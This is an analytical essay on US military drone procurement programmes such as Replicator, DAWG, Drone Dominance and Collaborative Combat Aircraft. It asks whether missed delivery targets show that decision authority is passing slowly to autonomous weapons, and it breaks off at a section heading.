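# Are procurement shortfalls evidence against the upward creep of military autonomy?

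## What does the argument from procurement shortfalls claim?

An autonomous weapon is one that can pick and attack a target by itself once a person has switched it on. The US Department of Defense has had a policy on such weapons since 2012, and since 2023 it has tried to buy very large numbers of drones with some autonomy. The best-known attempt is Replicator. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023 and promised to field several thousand cheap drones within 18 to 24 months. Current and former officials suggested in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) that units had received only hundreds when the time ran out in August 2025. The exact count is secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). The buying has since passed to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which absorbed Replicator, and to Drone Dominance,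 a programme for small one-way attack drones.

A procurement shortfall is the gap between the number of systems a programme promised by a date and the number units had by then. On one reading, shortfalls should reassure anyone worried about machines taking over military decisions, because if the Pentagon cannot get the drones, the drones cannot be deciding much. On another, contracts, budgets and factories have little to do with decision authority, meaning the choices a machine may make without a person approving each one. Both readings bear on upward creep, the gradual spread of that authority from single engagements to whole campaigns and finally to national choices about war. The pace matters because critics fear that autonomous weapons will escalate conflicts between nuclear-armed countries, as Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) reported, and machines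 that decide in seconds could do so before a human has time to intervene.

### The sceptical argument

Written out in steps, the sceptical argument runs:

1. The Pentagon promised large numbers of autonomous systems by fixed dates and delivered far fewer.
2. Nobody can give authority to a system that does not exist or has not reached a unit.
3. Machines gain authority at roughly the pace at which units receive them.
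4. Therefore machines are gaining authority over military decisions slowly.

No named author seems to make this argument explicitly. It is reconstructed from published criticism of the programmes, and it makes most sense as a reply to forecasts like the one in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), which took Replicator to promise a drastic shift towards highly autonomous, cooperating units. If Replicator was a sign that this shift was coming, its failure to deliver most of what was planned suggests that the shift is late.

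The critics don't go that far. In Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting*, William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, called the delays "totally predictable". He wanted to know how the Pentagon could test new technology properly before buying it in bulk and what strategy the weapons would serve, but he drew no conclusion about what commanders would let the drones decide.

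*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), written by a former Army aviation officer for the Carnegie Endowment, is the closest published work to this argument. Steckler sorts the obstacles into eight groups, from technical problems and budget politics to testing and human oversight, and uses autonomous drones as his main case. He expects AI to spread slowly through the US military in peacetime or a limited war, and cites Replicator's missed target as part of his evidence. But he does not infer from the number of systems delivered how much authority machines have. He argues that drones are still far from independent because uncrewed systems in Ukraine still need at least one human pilot, and because the best object-detection software that fits on a small device performs roughly 30 per cent worse than its laboratory version. He also finds it hard to foresee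 commanders losing their power to approve the use of force any time soon.

The reconstructed argument depends most on premise 3, about pace, which is also its least supported premise. Nobody can delegate a decision to an absent machine, but that only rules out delegation where there are no machines at all. A unit with ten drones can give them as much authority as a unit with ten thousand gives its own. The conclusion follows only if the number of systems and the authority people give them rise together, which is a factual claim that would need to be checked.

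### The opposing view

The rival argument, in the same form:

1. A missed delivery target reflects what happened in budgets, contracts and factories.
2. How much a machine may decide depends on its software, on officials' approval and on commanders' orders.
3. People can change all of these for systems that units already have, and for software that needs no production line.
4. Therefore a missed delivery target says little about how much authority machines have or will soon receive.

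Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande come closest to holding this view. In *Defining Autonomy*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), they call buying drones "the easy part" and place the lethal decision in the software that commands them. They describe autonomy both aboard the single drone, which may navigate and find targets on its own, and in an "orchestration" layer above it, which merges sensor feeds, assigns tasks and tracks hundreds or thousands of machines at once. They expect this layer will soon select and attack targets without a human operator in the loop. The summary in Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the software already does this "in the functional sense".

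Bondar and Mande complain that the Pentagon spends its effort on getting old systems to communicate with each other while Ukraine and Russia pull ahead. This does not support the claim that US machines are gaining authority quickly, but it does give a reason to look at something other than the number of drones.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* supplies the premise that a weapon is autonomous partly because of what it can do and partly because someone has chosen to let it do so. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Daniels (2026) likewise describes acquiring military AI and building troops' trust in it as "related but distinct" challenges. That distinction can help either side. Troops who distrust a drone may let it decide very little even after thousands have arrived. *The Machines Aren't Waiting*,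 from the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, raises doubts about Replicator's targets while warning that autonomy is advancing.

Machines could be gaining authority slowly, for the kinds of reasons Steckler gives, even if missed deliveries are poor evidence of this. Rejecting the argument from shortfalls therefore doesn't show that machines are gaining authority fast.

### What "more autonomy" can mean

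Some of the disagreement comes from the phrase "more autonomy", which can refer to at least three quantities.

- The number of systems in the hands of units. A procurement shortfall is a measurement of this and nothing else.
- The functions those systems perform without a person's approval. Flying a route, tracking a vehicle, ranking possible targets, choosing one and firing at it are separate functions, and a commander may allow some and withhold others.
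- The level of command at which the machine's decision lies. Attacking one vehicle is a tactical matter. Deciding which targets to hit over several weeks, and in what order, is operational. Whether to go to war, or to use nuclear weapons, is strategic.

A military can use a huge number of drones while letting them perform few functions without human approval. CSIS estimates that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, yet a typical mission still takes three to six people to get one small piloted drone onto a target. Conversely, a single planning program at a headquarters would have no airframe but would influence a whole campaign. In a January 2026 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth foresees AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps) in campaign planning, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The same article mentions a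 proposed limit at the strategic level, which would bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike.

Upward creep is mainly about the level of command. A shortfall in drones concerns their number, so it takes two inferences to get from the shortfall to a conclusion about creep.

### How US policy classifies weapons

The functions a weapon performs without approval also determine its legal category in the United States. The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The White House ordered another update in June 2026. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) contains three relevant definitions.

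A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may search for, track, identify and prioritise targets, determine when to fire and steer itself onto the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A specific target group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not simply any tank of a given model. The Switchblade 600, a small flying bomb that can circle before it strikes, belongs in this category. According to Just Security, a human did most of the flying in earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive.

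Once activated, an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably met that definition in the early 1990s, well before the current wave of AI.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon designed so that operators can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The familiar example is Phalanx, the radar-guided gun that US warships carry to defend against incoming missiles. It can detect and shoot at a missile by itself while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

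An autonomous weapon is defined by what it can do, while a semi-autonomous weapon is defined by what its users intend it to do. The same drone could therefore fall into either category, depending on its settings and orders. Anduril, for example, has marketed its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop" who can intervene, which matches the supervised category. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final call on each attack, so units reportedly run the Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon.

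Steckler reports that most of the drones Replicator had delivered by the deadline were Switchblades. If the thousands it had not delivered had been the same sort of weapon, full delivery would have greatly increased the number of systems, but soldiers would still have chosen the targets.

### From a budget request to permission to fire

A weapon goes through roughly seven stages before a unit uses it in combat: budget request, contract, production, delivery, training, approval for use, and rules of engagement. The stages overlap in practice, but putting them in order helps show where the evidence for each argument comes from.

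Congress may approve less money than the Pentagon requests, or approve it late. The government shutdown of 2025, for instance, delayed funding for various defence contracts. Officials may then sign contracts for fewer weapons than were announced, and manufacturers may struggle to find the motors, batteries and chips to build them. A shortfall can begin at any of these stages, but outsiders see it at delivery, when the weapons can be counted. T.S. Allen, who ran Replicator's first phase, spoke of hundreds of drones supplied and "thousands more on contract", according to DefenseScoop. Whether that is a failure depends partly on whether one counts the drones ordered or the drones delivered.

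Before a unit can use a delivered weapon, soldiers have to learn to operate it and officials have to approve it. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, while operators of larger drones need at least a year of schooling. Approval follows safety and reliability tests and a legal review, and it can take far longer than building the weapon. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, first flew in 2013, a year after the contract, but was not cleared for operations until 2019. For some autonomous weapons, the Directive also requires a review by senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, so part of the decision about authority comes well before the first delivery.

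Hegseth made much the same separation in a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarised its principles as holding that buying, testing or delivering a system does not count as success until operators have the personnel, policies, permissions and training to use it lawfully and safely. Hegseth later reissued the memo, so some details may differ in the corrected version (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo was meant to speed up approvals, but it did not change the existing rules on operational use, so permission to field a weapon remained separate from permission to fire it.

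Rules of engagement are commanders' orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force, and who must clear an attack. They can change a great deal while the hardware stays the same. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. He adds that rules of engagement for autonomous systems do not yet exist.

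So people grant authority mainly in the last two stages, approval for use and rules of engagement. Under the Directive, the commanders who run US operations may not use or modify a weapon outside what the Pentagon has approved for it. Rules of engagement then determine how much of the approved use a unit is allowed on a given day. Engineers set an outer limit before either stage, because no order can grant a function that the software lacks.

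### An invented case

Suppose the Army orders 1,000 attack drones and the manufacturer delivers 300 by the deadline. The shortfall is 70 per cent, and newspapers report that military autonomy is behind schedule. Each delivered drone flies itself to an area, spots vehicles and shows them to a soldier. It is a semi-autonomous weapon because it attacks only the vehicle the soldier picks.

Then the manufacturer sends a software update, and technicians load it onto all 300 drones. A drone can now attack any armoured vehicle inside a box that a soldier draws on a map. The drones are autonomous weapons in this mode because "any armoured vehicle" is a class of target, not a specific group. Senior officials approve the change, and the commander signs an order that allows the new mode in one valley. The next morning, 300 drones are allowed to choose what to attack. The shortfall is still 70 per cent,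 since the factory has shipped no more airframes.

If all 1,000 drones had arrived on time but nobody had written the update, the programme would have been a success, but the drones would not be choosing targets. If the commander withdrew the order a week later, the drones' authority would return to its original level, although the unit would still have the same 300 drones. The level of command doesn't change in any of these cases. Even when a drone picks a vehicle to target in a valley, people still decide whether to fight for the valley.

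The case is oversimplified in two ways. Changed software needs further testing, and turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one normally requires the senior review, though the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need. "One update and one order" may therefore take months of work. The sceptic's best reply seems to be that 300 drones may be too few to justify that work, in which case the shortfall would hold back the order after all.

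Something like the switch may already have happened in war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim that Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar put drones into a "Terminator mode" around mid-2024, and that the drones then killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The claim was unconfirmed when the journal discussed it in August 2026.

### Weighing a missed target

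The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much a piece of evidence should count. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio near 1 means the observation fits both hypotheses about equally well and should hardly change anyone's estimate, while a ratio far from 1 strongly favours one of them.

Here the observation is that the Pentagon missed its target, and the hypotheses are that machine authority is spreading slowly or that it is spreading fast. Hartung told Responsible Statecraft that the delays were predictable because the Pentagon had promised major progress within 18 months, which he said had never happened in the history of its weapons development. If he is right, the Pentagon would probably have missed the target under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the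 miss barely favours one over the other. A sceptic who thinks the shortfall is stronger evidence has to explain why a miss would be less likely if commanders were delegating quickly. The most promising explanation is a common cause, such as institutional caution or a shortage of testers, that slows both purchases and delegation.

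## How far did US drone programmes fall short, and why?

Replicator almost certainly missed its deadline, but the public evidence doesn't show by how much. Hicks's goal was "multiple thousands" of drones in several domains, such as air and sea, and she never gave a more exact number. Executives at some Replicator contractors told The Washington Times (2025) that they hadn't been given one either. The number delivered is also secret, so nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate a percentage. They can only compare a goal of "thousands" with a delivery of "hundreds".

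### What Replicator promised and bought

In *Move Fast and Scale*, a history published by Harvard's Belfer Center in June 2026, Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman trace the target to the summer of 2023. They wanted to counter China's advantage in numbers with drones cheap enough to lose, which the Pentagon calls "attritable", and to prove that the department could take a new technology from prototype to mass production quickly. A few advisers checked whether the armed services already had enough candidates that could be ready within two years, and concluded that they did. The phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains" came out of that check. Hicks then announced the goal before anyone had chosen any systems, and told few people in advance so that nobody in the Pentagon could weaken it.

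The target was thus partly a forecast and partly a way to put pressure on the Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman insist that it was realistic, but they also call it audacious and admit that it had no notable precedent. An official who sets a goal to shake up a bureaucracy should expect to miss it more often than one who bases it on a production schedule, whatever the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt testified in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could not meet Replicator's timelines except in very limited circumstances. Hicks had not yet approved any systems, so his prediction was not based on how well the drones could fly or find targets.

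The Pentagon has confirmed only some of what it bought. The January 2026 edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), lists two attack drones, the Switchblade 600 and Anduril's Altius-600. It also lists two small aircraft that Replicator's former director describes as reconnaissance drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. The Pentagon has mentioned uncrewed boats without naming them, and reporters have also named the Dive-LD, an Anduril undersea vehicle. Seven companies won work on software to coordinate the machines and let commanders direct them.

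Full delivery would therefore have included many drones used only for surveillance, and each would have counted towards the target just as a Switchblade did.

Price also contributed to the shortfall. Responsible Statecraft put the Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000 each, so 3,000 would cost more than $300 million. Hicks had planned to spend roughly $500 million a year on all of Replicator, including software. That budget could buy "multiple thousands" of drones only if most were much cheaper than the Switchblade 600, the best-known model.

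Time was short as well. Hicks approved the first batch in December 2023, and deliveries began in the spring of 2024. She approved the second, more software-focused batch only that summer, leaving about a year for contracts, production and delivery.

### The count at the deadline

The figure of "hundreds" comes largely from one person, T.S. Allen, who gave it on 21 August 2025 at an event recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025). He was describing the situation when he left the team, with thousands more drones on contract, and he called it "sort of mission accomplished".

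A month later the Congressional Research Service wrote that "one former defense official" had noted that only hundreds had been fielded by the summer. The links in its January 2026 edition suggest that this came from the Brookings event, so the official is probably Allen. The Washington Times and Responsible Statecraft then quoted the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop referred to several current and former officials but named only Allen for the number. The five reports of "hundreds" are therefore probably not five independent counts, since most seem to trace back to a single remark.

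Allen's number is also older than most retellings suggest. According to Hicks and Sherman, he left in June 2025, about two months before the deadline, and said that drones were "still rolling off the assembly line" at the time. The count was presumably higher by the end of August, but it may not have reached the thousands, because the factories would have had to deliver several times as many drones in those two months as they had in the year before.

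Better evidence comes from The Wall Street Journal, which reported on 26 September 2025 that the effort had fallen short. The story, summarised by the Taipei Times (2025), relied on people familiar with the programme and not on Allen's talk. The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the number, and it declined to give DefenseScoop any figures. In August 2025 Sarah Pearson, one of its innovation officials, described Replicator as a "prototype effort", although the plan was to field thousands of weapons.

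The Pentagon's silence about whether Replicator met its target is only weak evidence of failure, because it might not have announced a success. A former defence official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration saw Replicator as a Biden-era project and gave it very low priority. Hegseth told Congress in 2025 that the initiative had made "enormous strides toward" fielding multiple thousands of drones, but that does not show it met its target.

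Hicks and Sherman write that they "cannot say for sure" whether industry delivered enough by the end of August 2025. They maintain that the programme was on track when they left in January 2025 and that it may have reached the goal since. Both claims could be true even if the programme fell short at the deadline, and Hicks, a former deputy secretary, would probably have ruled out a shortfall if she could.

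Even an exact Replicator figure would leave out some of the drones that the same Pentagon office was buying for the same purpose. Aditi Kumar was second in command at the Defense Innovation Unit, which coordinated Replicator. She said at the Brookings event that the unit had funded autonomous systems both inside and outside the official programme.

### Why Replicator fell behind

The Journal's sources described several problems. Some systems were unreliable, and others were so expensive or slow to make that the Pentagon could not buy enough of them. Three of the roughly dozen systems were still in development when officials chose them. The Navy bought small reconnaissance boats from BlackSea Technologies before officials fully understood the boats' limits. The boats were never meant for long missions in the Pacific. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct many drones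 from different makers at once.

Several of these problems appeared during an exercise in California in August 2025. A BlackSea boat lost its steering and drifted away, a technical issue delayed the launch of an Anduril drone, and the software on several boats failed to identify targets correctly. Only the last was a failure of machine judgement, and the loss of steering would have disabled a crewed boat too.

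Kumar told the Brookings audience that such setbacks were a normal part of testing, and that the department was "blowing up some boats" and learning from it. She said the unit had deliberately bet on new firms and unproven designs, knowing that some would not reach hundreds or thousands of units within two years, because it wanted to widen the industry as well as fill an order. This is a reasonable defence of Replicator as a reform, but it concedes the charge that the programme missed its delivery date, since spending part of a fixed budget on risky firms and designs means delivering fewer drones on time.

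Allen, Replicator's former director, described a visit by an Army brigade commander to the programme's office in about May 2025. The brigade had no modern drones when the commander took charge. By the time of the visit it had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, and had found them among its most lethal weapons in recent exercises. His staff still spent about an hour listing what needed fixing. Allen thought that ground forces probably needed about ten times what Replicator had delivered.

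Replicator's managers disagree about its funding. Hicks and Sherman say the budget process broke down throughout the two years. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget in March 2024, six months late, when the programme was already about seven months old. It never passed one for 2025, so the Pentagon ran all year on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. Such a freeze hurts new programmes most because they have no previous year's funding to continue.

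Kumar, by contrast, said that the team "did not think this was a budgetary constraint". The department had money that other programmes were failing to spend, and the plan was to move it. The two accounts are consistent if Replicator had enough money in total but got it late. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon asked to shift $300 million in 2023 funds, secured $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025. Hicks and Sherman add that the published 2024 sum was smaller than the real one, because Congress and the Pentagon did not want to reveal which weapons the money paid for.

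The Washington Times's sources gave other explanations. Some blamed the preference for firms new to defence, whose products were not ready for production. Others mentioned California wildfires that may have slowed factories. One former official said the services bought less during the change of administration, so the Defense Innovation Unit had to make up the difference with its own purchases. The sources also described rivalry between the unit and the services, some of which did not much like the unit.

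Secrecy caused more mundane delays. The Defense Innovation Unit had no authority to classify information, a problem Hicks and Sherman admit they should have foreseen, so another office had to write the rules on what was secret. It finished them in spring 2024. The team also reviewed suppliers' computer security before naming them publicly.

Software was different because the difficulty there was autonomy itself. Kumar recalled that when Hicks announced "multiple thousands", everyone thought about hardware. Kumar later concluded that software was the real challenge, and that thousands of machines were little help to a commander who could not direct them together. Allen described a six-month "data sprint", in which the team gathered test results and operational records from across the department before companies could use them to develop autonomous behaviour. Both have some reason to stress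 the software, where they claim lasting progress, over the drone count. But their account matches that of the Journal's unnamed sources, who had little reason to exaggerate how hard the work was.

Kumar saw a threshold at about 30 drones, beyond which making them work together becomes much more complex. Replicator was meant to field thousands, but she said the department could not yet coordinate drones at that threshold, least of all drones of different types. The Journal had reported similar problems in Project Kahuna, a 2024 exercise in the Pacific, where drones from several makers, connected by Anduril's software, at times had trouble coordinating once they were out of their operator's sight.

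The late software for coordinating a mixed fleet explains less of the missed delivery date than it may seem. A Switchblade can leave the factory, reach a brigade and hit a tank without it. When that software is late, the drones still arrive, but a commander can't use them as a group, however many are delivered. The two problems overlap for some systems, since the Journal's sources said that certain platforms needed extensive work before they could operate autonomously at all. A boat that must cross an ocean alone is of little use until it can steer itself. But for the small aircraft on the public list, the size of the shortfall seems to have had little to do with the state of the autonomy.

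### DAWG and its budget

The Pentagon split up Replicator in the summer of 2025. Hegseth moved Replicator 2, its counter-drone half, to a new task force in August. The Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) in November that the rest had gone to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), under Special Operations Command. According to the Journal, DAWG had less than two years to deliver what the Pentagon needed, which pushed the target date from August 2025 to some time in 2027.

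In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the commander of US forces in the Pacific, said in Breaking Defense's *‘It’s alive’* that the project was alive and that his staff were running simulations and live exercises with it, though not in the Western Pacific. The drones were therefore still in practice areas, not in the region for which Hicks had ordered them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that DAWG would work on larger one-way attack drones and leave the small ones to Drone Dominance.

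DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Only $1 billion of this was in the ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion was to come from a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said such money can be spent over a longer period and suited a one-off increase in a field where the technology changes quickly. But this left almost the entire plan dependent on one bill in a year when the Republicans might lose a chamber of Congress.

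By September 2026 the bill looked increasingly likely to fail. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, told a defence conference that he did not know whether he would get the full sum. He warned in Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* that if DAWG did not get "something", the momentum of its first year would fade. Without reconciliation, DAWG would have only the $1 billion in the ordinary budget, if Congress approved it. That would be more than four times its 2026 budget but less than 2 per cent of the request.

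DAWG could easily deliver only a tiny fraction of its planned drones. Even if the cause were a bill that failed in the Senate, the gap would be far larger than Replicator's, because the size of a shortfall depends on how much was promised, and the White House can promise as much as it likes.

It is unclear how much of the $54.6 billion would go on drones in the first place. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped to present the budget, said that most of it was for developing new capabilities quickly. It is formally research money, which can pay for some equipment but does not usually buy large lots of one thing. Military Times gives a breakdown of a $53.6 billion request:

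- $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems
- $14.4 billion for defences against drones
- $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack
- $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", software that lets machines work together
- $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel

The drones themselves account for less than a third of the total, and the software that would make them cooperate for about a twelfth.

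Military Times describes this $53.6 billion as a request for "the Drone Dominance initiative", whereas Breaking Defense says it is for DAWG. Hegseth also told a meeting of the Association of the US Army, at a panel on an effort called Project Agincourt, that he was seeking roughly $50 billion in reconciliation funding for autonomous and robotic systems. Military Times describes the reconciliation funding as separate from the budget request, but adds that it is unclear from the request whether the two sums are the same money.

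Hegseth's figure and the $53.6 billion probably refer to the same request, so adding them together would be a mistake. Breaking Defense, reporting from the Pentagon's budget briefing, says the $53.6 billion was itself a reconciliation request. Hegseth's figure is close to it, and he called his a one-time investment, much as Hurst had done. If the sums were separate, the Pentagon would be seeking more than $100 billion for drones and related systems through special bills while struggling to pass the first. Still, nobody at the Pentagon appears to have said outright that the two are the same.

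Marks also complained about the variety of drones. On a visit to a special forces group in Alabama, he heard that it was running an exercise with six to eight different systems, each requiring different skills. He wants to standardise on one or two. The variety arose because the Pentagon's Replicator programme spread its orders over many firms to build up an industry, so units had to learn each firm's machine.

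At the Brookings event, Kumar had raised a related question about which part of the department would own and maintain the software over the long term. She did not know the answer, because the services led most of the purchases but the software had to work across all of them. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command looks like an attempt to solve this by putting a more permanent body in charge of buying than a temporary initiative or a working group. To speed up adoption, Hegseth asked officials at the Agincourt panel which rules he could remove without new legislation. A new command and fewer rules might shorten the wait for drones, but they would not produce software that can coordinate more than 30 of them.

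### Drone Dominance

The small drones in Drone Dominance are similar to the piloted models now ubiquitous in Ukraine. In December 2025 the Army said that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 of them over two years, with tens of thousands arriving in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. That averages about $2,900 a drone, so one Switchblade costs at least 34 times as much.

This programme tests factories in a way that Replicator did not. Kumar said that Replicator's quantities, though ambitious, "didn't really stress test" the supply chains, and that orders in the hundreds of thousands would reveal new problems with batteries and other critical components. Allen traced the battery problem to foreign minerals. Many of the smaller suppliers depend on them, and almost all processing of the critical ones takes place in China and Malaysia. Hicks and Sherman add that the Chinese firm DJI had nearly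 cornered the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts.

The early results suggest these worries were justified. By July 2026 only one firm, Neros, had delivered its first-round order in full. A firm that cannot get enough motors or batteries will deliver late whether its drones pick their own targets or a soldier steers them all the way.

Officials have meanwhile claimed larger quantities than the schedule provided for. Hegseth said at the Army association's meeting that the department would be dealing with "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems "this year" and millions later, whereas the Army had planned for tens of thousands in 2026. Michael's figure of a stockpile of about 500,000 drones is even harder to reconcile with the plan, because it exceeds everything the $1 billion was supposed to buy over two years. It could be right if it includes unfilled orders,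 or drones that the services bought through other programmes or already owned. Without a breakdown, it is little guide to how many new attack drones soldiers have, and it deserves the same suspicion as "multiple thousands".

Low prices also discourage autonomy. Allen said a small piloted drone costs about $1,000 in Ukraine, and a chip good enough to recognise and hit a tank's track would add another $1,000. The chip would take up about a third of Drone Dominance's average price per drone. Allen expected chips to become cheap enough within about two years. Until they do, a buyer who wants as many drones as possible for a fixed sum has a reason to leave the chip out.

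### Which obstacles lay in the autonomy?

One way to sort the causes is to ask which obstacles would have remained if the Pentagon had ordered the same number of drones with no autonomy, each controlled by hand throughout. Late budgets and the battery shortage would have remained, so they were not problems with autonomy. The difficulty of getting boats to recognise targets would have disappeared.

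By this test, most causes of the delivery delays had little to do with autonomy, but many of the delivered drones' shortcomings did. Sceptics can fairly cite those shortcomings, because if software for mixed fleets is still poor, commanders can delegate less to it. The evidence that it is poor comes from exercises and from the people who managed the software work, not from the number of drones delivered by August 2025.

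None of these accounts cites Directive 3000.09 as a cause of the missed deadline, though Kumar listed working through the policy among the remaining tasks.

The last row of the table has the weakest evidence. UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons* repeats the Journal's statement that troops struggled to work out how to use some systems, which the Journal attributes to unnamed sources. Allen's brigade commander is a counterexample, since his unit had learned to use its drones well enough to produce a long list of faults.

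| Reported cause | Evidence | Did the obstacle lie in the autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late and none for 2025 (Hicks and Sherman). Most of DAWG's 2027 request hangs on one bill (Breaking Defense). | No. A late budget delays any new purchase. |
| Components and factories | Battery minerals come mostly through China and Malaysia (Brookings Institution). Wildfires may have slowed some plants (The Washington Times). | Mostly no. The exception is the recognition chip, which could double the price of a $1,000 drone. |
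| Contracting | Greenwalt predicted the delay in 2023 (Congressional Research Service). Officials chose three systems that were still in development (Taipei Times). | Mostly no, although some of the unfinished work was on making platforms autonomous. |
| Software to control mixed fleets | Kumar called software the real challenge and saw a threshold at about 30 drones (Brookings Institution). The Journal's sources agreed (Taipei Times). | Yes. It limited what the drones could do together more than how many arrived. |
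| Unreliable systems | A boat lost its steering and other boats misidentified targets (Taipei Times). A software glitch led to a collision between drone boats, and the Pentagon paused a contract of nearly $20 million (Responsible Statecraft). | In part. The steering failure was mechanical, while the misidentified targets and the collision were failures of software. |
| Units unsure how to use them | Troops struggled with some systems (UNN). One special forces group was juggling six to eight types, each needing different skills (Breaking Defense). | Mostly no. Hand-flown drones of eight types would need as much training or more, though working out what to entrust to a machine is a problem of autonomy. |

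## Do the number of systems and the authority given to them rise together?

The sceptical argument depends on numbers and authority moving together. If they did, a military with few machines of some type would let them decide little, a military with many would let them decide a lot, and neither quantity would change much while the other stayed the same. The two can be examined separately in three cases: the US Air Force's new uncrewed jets, Ukraine's small attack drones, and the older guns and missiles that defend ships and troops against air attack. These hand-picked cases can show whether one quantity has changed without the other, but they cannot establish a correlation for weapons in general.

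### The Air Force's uncrewed jets

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that flies with crewed fighters, carries extra missiles and sensors for them, and takes instructions from their pilots. On 17 June 2026 the U.S. Air Force announced production contracts for two models, General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. The contracts were awarded four months early, and the Air Force plans to buy over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to its announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

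The planned number of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) has grown quickly. In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) reported that the Air Force expected to order more than 100 in five years. By October 2026, according to Stassis's *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (2026), the goal was 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, as part of an eventual fleet of 1,000. Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) treats 500 as the minimum for the first version alone. The figure of 1,000 began as a planning assumption of two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters, so it reflects the size of the fighter fleet more than the software's capabilities.

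The rule on weapons does not appear to have loosened over this period. The Air Force set it out in July 2026, after a prototype of the Anduril jet fired a missile for the first time. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release one. The later goal of 500 was still for "semi-autonomous" aircraft.

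The test shows more clearly than the rule what the jet does by itself. Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, quotes an Anduril executive's account. The jet took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, a running record of a target's position and movement. An operator told the jet to engage the target, which existed only as data, and the jet fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programmes, said the test showed that a CCA could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

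White's phrase could cover different degrees of autonomy. If the parameters specify one aircraft on one track, the human has chosen the target and the machine handles the mechanics of the shot. If a pilot could set them to include any hostile fighter in a block of sky for the next ten minutes, the jet would choose the target, although a human would still have "decided" to release weapons in a loose sense. The July test was clearly the first kind. The public announcements give no limit on how broad the parameters may become, and that limit would be better evidence of whether CCAs are gaining authority than the size of the order.

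Software took over other functions within about a year of the first flights, in August and October 2025. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave an Anduril jet high-level directives, and the jet's software interpreted them and worked out the manoeuvres for simulated combat tasks. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in November Shield AI's Hivemind software flew CCAs in formation and ran tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Software took on more of the flying and tactics while the Air Force had only a tiny fleet of test aircraft, though success in a test does not mean that a commander has allowed the function in war.

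### Buying the software separately

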